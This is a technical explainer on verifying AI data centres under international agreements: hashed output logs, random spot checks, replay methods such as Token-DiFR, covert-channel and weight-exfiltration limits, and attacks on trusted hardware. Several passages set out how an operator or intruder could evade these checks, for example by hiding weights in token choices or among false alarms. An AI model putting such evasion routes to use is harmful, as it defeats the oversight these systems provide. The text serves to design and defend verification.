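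Splitters let the operator detect misconduct but not prevent it. If the verifier's processor sent out a line of a user's conversation instead of a hash, the operator would notice the mismatch only after the data had gone down both fibres. Someone would then have to raise an alarm, and Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel for such disagreements as an unsolved problem.

### Why one hash must cover several tokens

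Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text, but a verifier who can list all the likely texts can hash each one and look for a match. This is easy if each hash covers only one token, because a language model's vocabulary holds about 200,000 tokens. The verifier could hash them all in advance and read the replies almost as quickly as they arrived.

Each further token multiplies the possibilities by 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the verifier has a chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, which compute 200 trillion hashes a second. In a month, the chip could try

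200 × 10¹² × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁰

texts. Three tokens allow 8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, which the chip would exhaust in 40 seconds. Four tokens would take it about three months and five tokens about 50,000 years. The Bitcoin figure favours the attacker, because a chip for hashing these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower.

Real sentences are easier to guess because most combinations of tokens are nonsense. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the chip would try every plausible six-token sequence in under two hours and every seven-token sequence in about two months. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend either sending at least 10 tokens together or hashing many packets together, for example 100. With 10 tokens, the time rises to more than 100 million years.

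Some text is much more predictable than that. A chatbot's stock refusal might be 15 tokens long, but a verifier who has seen it before needs only one guess. The hashed data may also include details the verifier would have to guess, such as the time of the reply, but a time in whole seconds adds little protection because the verifier knows when the hash arrived. Hashing packets from many users together is safer, because the verifier would have to guess all their messages at once.

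Checking a larger batch takes more computation. A single hash for a month of traffic would be impossible to guess, but checking it would mean recomputing the month's work. A batch of 100 packets can be recomputed quickly and is still long enough to resist guessing.

### The size of the archive

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a site with 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs of the Hopper generation, all of them busy all year. Each GPU writes 2,000 tokens a second, and each token leaves in its own 200-byte message:

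100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB per second.

This comes to 1,260 petabytes of plain text a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The verifier receives 200 million 32-byte hashes a second, one for each message, and has to store about 200 petabytes of them a year. The operator would need 45,000 28-terabyte disks for the plain text. At the early 2026 price of about €500 each, these would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

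The assumed speed is realistic. In the feasibility study, Cankaya uses figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published about its own service to calculate a speed of 385,000 tokens a second for a unit of 256 GPUs, or about 1,500 per GPU.

The €22.5 million covers only bare disks for one copy of one year's replies. It excludes the servers that run the disks, electricity, backups, replacement disks, and the staff who guard and maintain the system. The verifier's disks would cost another €3.6 million at the same price. The figure also excludes users' prompts, but even long prompts would probably add only about a tenth, because the operator can store each one whole instead of one token at a time.

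The rest of the traffic, such as engineers' logins and saved models, matters more. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at an AI data centre as an open research question. When he costed the taps, he allowed for 100 times as much traffic as the replies alone, and disks for that much data would cost €2.25 billion a year. The true figure should be far lower, because the operator would not need second copies of files it already keeps, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the mix.

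However, most of each 200-byte message is formatting. In OpenAI's format, the token "Hello" takes up five characters, and the rest is labels that hardly change between messages. An operator could compress the labels or rebuild them when needed, and could send several tokens in each message. Hashing 100 messages together would cut the verifier's share from 200 petabytes to 2.

The archive creates a privacy risk. The verifier never receives the text, but the operator has to keep a year of conversations that it might otherwise have deleted, and a thief who got into the archive could read them. An operator that erased a conversation at a user's request would also be unable to produce the text behind its hash, which counts as failing the check in the full system that Cankaya outlines. Cankaya says only that the law on keeping such data will vary from case to case.

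### Why a few thousand checks are enough

At one hash per message, the example site would produce 6.3 quadrillion hashes a year, far too many to check. The verifier can instead pick hashes at random, using the same arithmetic as the memory chiplet's spot checks. If 0.1% of the entries are false, the chance that 3,200 checks all miss them is

0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.04,

so the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 checks the chance would be 63%, and with 10,000 it would be 99.995%. The number of entries in the log does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks work equally well on a log of a billion entries and on one of a trillion.

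The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which entries the verifier will pick, and that a check always recognises a false entry. The hashes help with the first condition because they commit the operator to every entry before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't change only those.

At the example site, 0.1% of the output is 200,000 tokens a second, the work of 100 GPUs. An operator that misreported the work of ten GPUs would have about a 27% chance of being caught in each round of 3,200 checks. If it continued, its chance of being caught at least once would reach 96% after ten rounds. Cankaya relies on this growing risk for deterrence, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to go undetected in every round.

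Random checks are unlikely to find a single harmful reply. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 GPUs would answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,200 checks would have about a one in five million chance of including the reply in question. But somebody who complains about a reply usually knows when it arrived, so investigators could go straight to that part of the log and demand the text.

Honest entries can also fail a check, for example because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If this happened to one honest entry in 10,000, 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm, the same as their chance of catching the operator with ten hidden GPUs. One mismatch therefore can't prove cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the typical faults in trials and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheater could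 hide among the false alarms until the verifier got used to dismissing them. The draft does not yet include a procedure to prevent this, and Cankaya describes the investigation as partly a political question.

### What could still get out

The warden narrows the hidden channels but doesn't close them. For timing, Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit of about 19 bits per 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, or 1.9 kilobits a second. This limit holds only if the device also sends the packets in a fixed order. Fixing the number of packets for each connection would lower it much further. Cankaya roughly estimates 100 bits a second for a well-protected boundary. Nobody has measured the rate on real traffic, and he considers it the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the outer boundary are enough.

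The limit is lower for failures. An interrupted reply can convey at most about 13 bits. Based on the failure rate Meta reported while training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 GPUs, which together could carry about one kilobit. An operator that reported many more failures would attract attention.

At 1.9 kilobits a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of the building would take more than 130 years, and at 100 bits a second about 2,500 years. A short result, such as a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question, would get through in seconds at either speed. The limits therefore protect well against the theft of a model but poorly against undeclared work with a short result. They also don't cover information hidden in the wording of the replies, which is a much larger channel. Closing that channel would take either exact replay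 or a warden that adds a little noise to the model's token probabilities.

Incoming traffic is less restricted. The warden scrubs its headers too, but rewriting users' prompts without changing their meaning is difficult, and a clumsy change would spoil the answers. Cankaya accepts in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that an operator could therefore send hidden instructions into the data centre and run undeclared work there, and that the device would only make it hard to get the results out.

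All these limits assume that no data leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues mention that data could bypass the device through radio signals, power lines or heat, and leave the defence against this to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both parties jointly monitor a data centre's fences, cameras and entrances, as inspectors did under the START nuclear arms treaty, and describes this as feasible in less than two years. This monitoring could stop someone from carrying out chips or disks, but it would not detect a radio signal. Cankaya would install sensors and shielding against radio leaks, and expects to keep leaks below a few kilobits a second but not to stop them completely.

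Data can also leave through a cable to a second data centre, which companies may want so that two sites can train a model together. Logging everything on such a link would be expensive because it carries so much data. Cankaya suggests treating each site as a separate unit and sampling the links between them at random, so that the operator never knows which fibre the verifier is recording.

### The precedent in financial markets

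Stock exchanges already record their network traffic for regulators. The European Union's MiFID II rules require timestamped evidence of trading that can withstand a legal audit. According to Cankaya, Deutsche Börse uses 60 Arista devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and capture the traffic on its exchange network. These devices are built around field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. FPGAs can do simple, fixed tasks very quickly without running any software.

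Commercial taps are fast enough for the example site's 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. Cankaya lists some that handle up to 400 gigabits a second. One model records times to within 100 picoseconds and holds 60 terabytes of evidence. The example site would fill that in 25 minutes, so it would still need the separate archive.

Exchanges also have to deal with people who hide what they are doing. In 2013, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered the firm Panther Energy Trading and its principal to pay $2.8 million for spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Investigators detect spoofing from the sequence and timing of many small messages, so a record with gaps would be much less useful.

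But the traders being monitored don't own the exchange and can't enter the room where the taps are, whereas an AI operator owns the building, the cables and the power supply. The exchange and its regulator also don't need hashes, because the regulator may read the orders. And a tap that only copies light can break without interrupting trade, while the Secure Gateway Device has to receive and resend every packet, so its failure would disconnect the data centre. Cankaya calculates that a unit of GPUs selling 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day, so the operator would insist on spare devices.

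Exchanges have therefore shown that a tap can capture and timestamp every message at the necessary speed, but they have not tested whether two parties who distrust each other can share one. Government networks are only slightly more useful as a precedent. Until May 2026, a US directive required civilian agencies under the strictest logging rules to keep complete copies of their network traffic, but only for 72 hours.

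### From a simulation to a device

Nobody has built a Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and a small Python simulation. The simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, and the example site would need a device about 8,000 times as fast.

Hashing is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve hashing circuits, occupying about 13% of a mid-range FPGA, could together process 410 gigabits a second. The warden is harder to build because it has to track every open connection and alter packets without breaking any connections. The closest existing machine is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built from a programmable network switch. It can follow 200,000 connections at once but was designed for a single owner who trusts it. Cankaya says nobody has yet hard-wired an active warden into an FPGA, and he counts this among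 the engineering problems most ready to be worked on.

Devices simpler than network taps are further along in development. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes taps as "more involved" than limiting how fast servers can exchange data. Such a limit is meant to prevent training while allowing a finished model to answer questions, and Amodo has built a prototype using data processing units. For the Secure Gateway Device, Cankaya and colleagues propose starting with one AI server, one FPGA-based gateway and one verification server. A larger site would need more of the same hardware, but this small trial would not test how to guard a whole building.

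## How would an auditor check what the log contains?

When the operator's text matches a hash in the log, the auditor knows that the text left the data centre but not which model produced it. The operator may have declared one chatbot and served the reply from another, or from a cheaper, compressed copy of the declared one. An undeclared program may also have produced the text. An attestation could show what produced it if the auditor trusts the server's hardware. Otherwise the auditor needs replay, which means running the logged request again on the declared model and comparing the result with the logged reply.

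Replay requires the model's weights and the user's conversation, and few operators would hand either to a rival. The verifier has no reason to trust a replay run on the operator's own servers. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume a separate cluster that the verifier trusts to make the comparison, but that never shows the verifier the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests blocking all output from such a machine except its decision, so that the machine doesn't become a new way to steal the weights.

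A cryptographic proof that the model produced the reply would in principle make replay unnecessary, but generating one can be very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take about six days.

### Why the same request can give different replies

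An auditor can run a logged request again and compare the new output with the recorded one, but the words often differ even when the operator is honest.

One reason is that the serving software deliberately picks tokens at random. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, favouring high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks lower-scoring tokens. The software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so an auditor who has the seed can repeat the draw. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token and needs no random numbers.

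A model can give different replies to the same request even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

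The cause is rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which the chip rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

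Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up so many numbers that small differences reach the final scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

The order of the additions depends on other users' requests, because a server processes requests in batches and a GPU's kernels split long sums among its cores in whatever way is fastest for the current batch. The same question can therefore produce different sums at busy and quiet times. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a common serving program, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of GPUs also alters replies, especially those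 of reasoning models, whose long chains of thought can diverge after an early rounding difference.

In *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, Cankaya tested dozens of set-ups and found that nearly all gave exactly the same result every time if nothing in the set-up changed. An auditor with the same GPUs and software could therefore reproduce a reply exactly, provided the operator had also logged which requests shared each batch. But checking one user's reply would mean rerunning the whole batch, including other users' conversations.

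### Measuring how far a reply departs from its replay

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far each logged token is from the one the auditor would expect. It then tests whether rounding could explain the differences, so it doesn't require an exact match.

The auditor gives the model the question and the logged reply together, and the model calculates the scores for every position in a single pass. It bases each score on the logged text before that position, so an early mismatch doesn't carry over to later positions. This is also three to five times as fast as generating the reply again.

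The shared seed then removes most of the remaining freedom. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number.

With the seed, the auditor can regenerate the random numbers. Suppose the temperature is 1, the model scores "Queens" at 5.0 and "New" at 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.30 and 0.75. The totals are 5.30 and 5.35, so the auditor expects "New". If the log contains "Queens", the gap is only 0.05, which rounding may well explain. If the log contains a token with a total of 1.30, the gap is 4.05, which is far too large for rounding to explain. Without the seed, the auditor could say only that "Queens" and "New" were both plausible.

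Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. They ran some copies with deliberately wrong settings and others with the right settings on different GPUs. More than 98% of tokens from the correctly configured copies matched the auditor's exactly. The table shows how many tokens the method needed to distinguish wrong settings from ordinary rounding differences.

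| Wrong setting | Two models with 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B, with honest copies on different GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Model's working memory of the conversation compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Reliably detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most | Not reliably detected |
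| One token in 100 picked at random from the top two | A few thousand at most | Not reliably detected |

When the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the provider, the method also found the last two faults on Qwen3-30B within a few thousand tokens. A replay facility should therefore match the operator's set-up as closely as it can. One honest set-up, which used different serving software, differed from the reference about as much as a copy with compressed working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main results and suggest that users decide whether such a difference matters.

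A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how surprising the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matched the expected value. The check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

The token counts matter for the random checks described earlier because one hash may cover only about 100 tokens. If an operator compresses the model for all its users, the auditor can pool thousands of entries and will detect the change. If the operator compresses it for only one reply in 1,000, a round of 3,200 checks will include about three of those replies, each probably too short to prove the change. The 96% chance of detection assumed that a check always recognises a false entry, which is reasonable for text from an entirely different source but not for text from a slightly altered copy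 of the declared model.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. As the model generates text, the operator's server records a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the auditor compares it with a fingerprint from the replay. But an operator could get text from any source, run the declared model over it afterwards and record genuine fingerprints, so a match would show only that the model had processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

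Both methods require the weights, so outsiders can check a closed model only if its owner brings it to the replay facility. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so the auditor has to treat more replies as honest.

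### How much could leak through the replies

An intruder who controls the server could use any differences that an auditor accepts as rounding error to leak the model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sets an upper limit on how much could leak this way without detection.

In this design, a gateway logs every request and reply, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and its code. An isolated verification server replays a random selection of entries, and a security team investigates large discrepancies. An intruder may control everything the model server sends, but must not be able to choose the seeds, alter the log or predict the selection.

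The verification server sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if the model could plausibly have produced it with the given seed. An implausible token is suspicious if it is among the model's eight highest-scoring choices, and dangerous if it is not. The number of tokens the server would accept at a position limits how much hidden information that position can carry. One acceptable token leaves no room for hidden information, and two allow at most one bit. In the experiments, the server would accept more than one token at only about 2% of positions.

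For Qwen3-30B, this reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. The false-positive rate was 0.01%, which means one honest token in 10,000 was wrongly classed as dangerous. The abstract prints the rate as 10⁻² without the percent sign, which would make it a hundred times higher. The result comes from at most 250,000 tokens, so the false-positive rate is based on about 25 false alarms.

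Even such a low rate adds up, because it applies to tokens and not to whole replies. The chance that an honest 500-token reply contains at least one dangerous token is

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.05,

so a rule that flagged every such reply would accuse one in 20. The security team has to combine evidence from many tokens, and the paper leaves open whether to group them by user, by machine or by period, because nobody knows in advance how an intruder would spread out a theft. If 1% of messages were part of a theft and the team wanted to find 100 of them before acting, it would need to check about 12,460 messages to be 99% sure of finding that many.

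Cankaya and colleagues apply the 0.5% limit to a whole data centre. Qwen3-30B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is a little under 0.1 bit. With 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second, the leak could reach

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a model of that size could leak out in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Without any replay, it would take 20 minutes. The rate is also about 20,000 times the upper limit for hidden signals in packet timing, which makes the replies by far the largest gap in the Secure Gateway Device.

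*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* itself gives more than 200 days for a model of the same size. The figures differ because it assumes a service that sends a terabyte a day, whereas the replies at Cankaya's example site could carry about 70 times as much. Both figures are worst cases, in which the intruder controls every reply and uses all the available freedom perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that every GPU is always busy. If whoever receives the stolen data did not know the seeds, the limit would tighten to the paper's rough estimate of 0.02 bits per token, which would stretch the 2.3 days to about 12.

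Replay also can't detect a leak that is part of the declared model's normal behaviour. If the model reveals secrets in its replies, the replay will reproduce those replies and show no discrepancy.

### Making replies exactly repeatable

If honest replies never varied, the auditor would have no differences to allow for, and this gap would close. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this on fixed hardware by rewriting the kernels so that they always add numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size. When a model refers back to 1,000 tokens of conversation, for example, the usual kernel might split the work into four parts of 250 on one occasion and a different number of parts on another. The new kernel always uses parts of 256, with a shorter one at the end. Other users' requests then no longer affect the sum, and all 1,000 answers to the Feynman request were identical.

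In a speed test with a small model on one GPU, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. Some improvements to the kernels cut the 55 seconds to 42. The company had not tried hard to make the kernels fast.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built similar kernels into a leading model released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that one kernel keeps each conversation's calculation on a single core, while a second spreads it over several cores when some would otherwise be idle. Both add the numbers in the same order. The report describes the total overhead as "minimal" and the overhead of these two kernels as "negligible", but gives no percentage.

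Other measurements vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's repeatable mode. Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns when they served bigger models on four GPUs under various loads. Their system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that would otherwise make the software switch kernels as the load changes.

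| Method | Cost compared with standard software |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 1.6 times as long, after improvement |
| SGLang's repeatable mode, measured by LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| SGLang's repeatable mode, measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token |
| Repeatable mode of vLLM, another serving program, measured by Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per token |
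| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | "Minimal"; no figure |

Detent's low overhead depends on tuning it for the kind of traffic the service receives, and with settings for another kind it can take four times as long. An operator could also make only some replies repeatable, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable reply can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. The paper proposes generating replies at full speed, checking them in a fixed order and regenerating from the first token that differs.

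Exact checking should also be quick, and fixed kernels alone don't guarantee this. An auditor processes a finished reply in one pass, whereas the server generated it token by token, and the two methods can group the same sums differently. Xin and colleagues studied the same problem in training, where one program recalculates the probabilities of text that another has generated. The probabilities matched exactly for between 1% and 48% of tokens with standard software, and for all tokens with Detent.

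Even then, the replies repeat exactly only on the same type of GPU running the same software, so the replay facility would need its own supply of the type of chip the operator uses. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that ordinary software could imitate the chips' rounding instead. So far, researchers have done this for individual arithmetic units, but not for a whole model. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary for services that use mixed hardware.

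Cankaya and colleagues also consider leaving the rounding as it is and having the active warden, instead of the server, choose each token. The server would send the warden the scores of about 50 candidates, and the warden would add enough noise to drown out the rounding differences before choosing. The researchers estimate that the extra trip would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to calculate a token. Nobody has yet tested whether that much noise would spoil the replies.

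### Judging whether a verified exchange broke a rule

A perfect replay can confirm that the declared model gave a user instructions for making a nerve agent, but not whether doing so broke a rule. Cankaya and colleagues leave that question to a later stage.

A simple program could check some rules. For example, an agreement might limit how many GPU temperature readings may leave the site, because no replay can reproduce them, and the program could count them in the logged data. A rule about dangerous advice requires a checker that can interpret text, and the first candidate is a guard model inside the replay facility. It could be much larger and slower than one that screens live traffic, since no user is waiting for its output. The parties could agree on a written list of forbidden subjects, like the one Anthropic's classifiers are based on, and each could check the guard's hash before every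 session.

False alarms are also easier to handle in an audit. A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges would produce about three false alarms in a round of 3,200, few enough for people to read carefully. But since random checks rarely find any harmful replies, the guard would be most useful for exchanges that someone had complained about.

Confidentiality depends partly on who chooses the guard. If the verifier could install any classifier, it could use the verdicts to learn whether a conversation mentioned a certain company or research project. Both sides would therefore need to inspect the guard, and the facility could release only a total for each round unless the guard found a violation. Confidentiality is also harder to protect because one hash may cover several users' messages. The facility needs all of those messages to check the hash, but it can do that automatically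 and pass only the disputed exchange to a reviewer.

People would still have to decide the doubtful cases. The operator's staff may already have access to the conversations, but they have an interest in finding no violation. Inspectors from both sides could read the flagged exchanges together inside the facility and take out only an agreed finding. For the narrower case of suspected weight theft, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes counting warnings under pseudonyms that change at regular intervals, and looking more closely only when a count passes a set limit. It also proposes that reviewers contact the users concerned, so that anyone with a legitimate reason for an unusual request can explain it and appeal.

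## Can the operator and the verifier both trust the hardware?

An auditor who replays a log has to trust the device that recorded it, and so does the operator whose data passed through the device. The operator keeps the device in its own building, where engineers could open it and change how it works. The verifier may have designed the device or chosen its supplier, and could have hidden a function in it that copies trade secrets or shuts the data centre down.

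### When the attacker owns the machine

A remote intruder can only send data to a machine and hope that its software mishandles some of it. If that works, the maker can usually fix the flaw on every machine with an update. The machine's owner can also take the chip to a laboratory and X-ray it, disturb its power supply or cut it open. A company with 100,000 identical accelerators can afford to ruin a few dozen while its engineers learn to open one without leaving a mark. The engineers can work without interruption, and no log records their failed attempts. If the owner is a state, it may also be able to order a domestic supplier to hand over the design files.

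Anyone who extracts the signing key from a single chip can undermine attestation. Makers give each chip its own key, so one extracted key does not compromise the other chips. But whoever holds it can sign false statements on any computer, and a remote verifier will see a valid signature that appears to come from a genuine chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the problem as especially severe when the same chip both runs the AI work and checks it. Tighter security may then mean delaying or changing the whole chip, which goes against the maker's commercial interests. Hardware security academics told the interviewers that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. A separate verification device avoids this conflict, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a device added after manufacture may be easier for an owner to disconnect.

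### Seals, sensors and keys that erase themselves

The protection a device needs depends partly on whether its owner fears discovery. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to cheat without anyone noticing, from overt ones, who don't care who notices. An enclosure that reveals tampering may deter a state that wants to appear to keep an agreement. It won't deter a state that has openly left the agreement, so in that case the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor or extract its keys.

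**A tamper-evident seal** carries a random pattern that is hard to copy, such as flakes of glitter set in lacquer. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and check the seal against that photograph at every visit. An operator could still open the device the day after a visit and run forbidden work until the next one, so the time between inspections limits how long cheating can go unnoticed.

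**A tamper-responding enclosure** reacts as soon as someone breaks into it. Banks have long used encryption modules with fine conducting tracks around the inside of the case and a battery-powered circuit that monitors them. If a drill breaks a track, the circuit erases the keys. In a newer design, the device calculates its key from tiny electrical irregularities in the cover, so damaging the cover destroys the key even when the device has no power. Without its keys, the device can no longer sign attestations or decrypt a protected model. The accelerator beside it might still run other models, so Petrie and Aarne want the response to disable the accelerator as well.

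Permanent disablement makes false alarms expensive. Suppose a site has 100,000 enclosures and each raises a false alarm once in 100 years. The site would lose 1,000 accelerators a year. If each enclosure instead has three sensors and responds only when two agree, one faulty sensor can't destroy an accelerator. But an attacker then has to defeat only two sensors, rather than all three as they would if any one sensor could trigger the response.

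If every repair meant opening an enclosure, inspectors at the 200,000-GPU site that Cankaya and colleagues describe would have to witness about 96 legitimate openings a day, and a dishonest operator could try to hide an attack among them. Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing regular maintenance or setting up the machines to tolerate some broken parts, which could stay sealed in until the next joint inspection. They also want enclosures to work with liquid cooling and standard network connections, so designers must protect each opening where a pipe or cable passes through the walls.

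Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon itself. AMD also makes FPGAs, the type of chip that Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway.

### What the attacks on TEEs mean for attestation

The trusted execution environments (TEEs) in ordinary servers lack such enclosures. SecurityWeek and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) report that in 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers showed that inexpensive equipment can expose data inside current Intel and AMD TEEs and defeat the attestations of those processors and of NVIDIA's GPUs.

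The makers say their TEEs were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) responds to one of the attacks by repeating that they are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for planning no mitigations, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for declining to address another attack. AMD made an exception in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which places an attack that needs physical access outside the company's threat model but lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for several generations of its server processors.

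This position is reasonable for the usual customer, such as a bank that rents servers from a cloud company. The bank mainly fears other customers, remote intruders and careless administrators. Few people can enter the server hall, and the cloud company would lose business if it let one of them attack a machine. Under an AI agreement, however, the party suspected of cheating may own the hall, so the verifier needs protection against physical attacks, which the chip makers have declined to promise.

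A forged attestation would defeat several of the designs described earlier. An operator could remove a guard and still supply evidence that it was running. A key server that releases a model's weights only to an approved TEE might release them to a machine that lets its owner copy them. Proof-of-Guardrail is less vulnerable because the developer rents its server from Amazon and would need help from someone inside Amazon's data centre to forge the proof by physical means. Attestation is therefore still useful against anyone without physical access to the machine, but an operator with that access also needs physical supervision.

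A weakness in the protocol can also mislead a user even when the attestation is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to a TLS connection. The attestation identifies the server's software but not its location. An attacker can therefore make a user's device check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data, was among the affected systems. For a data centre, a verifier could accept attestations only from chips it has inspected, but this would still not prove which machine a particular connection reached.

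### Flaws that no update can fix

A maker can replace a chip's firmware, but not its wiring or the small permanent program that checks the firmware when the chip starts. An error in either lasts as long as the chip. Sometimes new firmware can avoid the faulty part or turn it off, though this usually makes the chip slower or removes features. Otherwise the owner has to replace the chip, or the verifier has to stop relying on it.

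Old chips can also remain vulnerable because their makers no longer support them. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) describes a researcher's report that software may be unable to lock certain settings that control how two older processor families find data in memory. AMD no longer issues security updates for these processors, and says that the risk to customers is greatly limited because an attacker would already need administrator rights. That requirement does little to protect a verifier, because an operator has administrator rights on every machine it owns. An agreement that relies on a chip would therefore need the maker to support the chip for as long as the agreement lasts, and to treat the chip's owner as a possible attacker when deciding which flaws to fix.

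Separate verification hardware would limit the damage from a flaw. If the flaw were in a network card that only checks traffic, the parties could replace the card and keep the accelerators. If it were in the accelerators, they would have to scrap the most expensive part of the data centre or accept evidence they no longer trusted.

### Finding changes made at the factory

An enclosure protects a chip only after the chip is sealed inside. Before then, a designer or factory worker could have added a hardware Trojan, a small circuit with a hidden purpose. Attestation can't rule this out, because the altered chip itself produces the signature.

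To check a finished chip thoroughly, specialists take it apart layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design layout. All About Circuits describes a trial of this method on four chips, made in 90- to 28-nanometre processes. One team altered the digital layouts after manufacture, so that the chips no longer matched them exactly. A second team took thousands of images and searched several hundred thousand logic cells for the differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also wrongly flagged about 500 cells. Current AI accelerators have far more circuits, and much smaller ones, so they would be harder to check.

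Software already does much of the comparison, but it has to be trained on microscope images, which chip makers treat as confidential. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) proposes that a factory train the software on artificial images and share only the trained program with outside laboratories. In tests on real images, a program trained this way outperformed one trained on a small set of real images. This could help a factory cooperate with inspectors from a rival country, though the inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had trained the program to ignore a particular circuit.

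Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can check only a sample. Suppose a factory delivers 20 chips for network gateways, and the parties destroy ten at random and install the rest. If the factory altered all 20, the first complete teardown should reveal it. If it altered only one, the inspectors have a 50% chance of picking that chip, and otherwise it goes into service. One altered gateway chip could be enough to let data out unnoticed. Sampling works better for accelerators, because a large undeclared job would need many altered ones. As with the memory chiplet's spot checks, 300 teardowns would probably catch an alteration affecting 1% of a large delivery, provided the inspectors recognised it.

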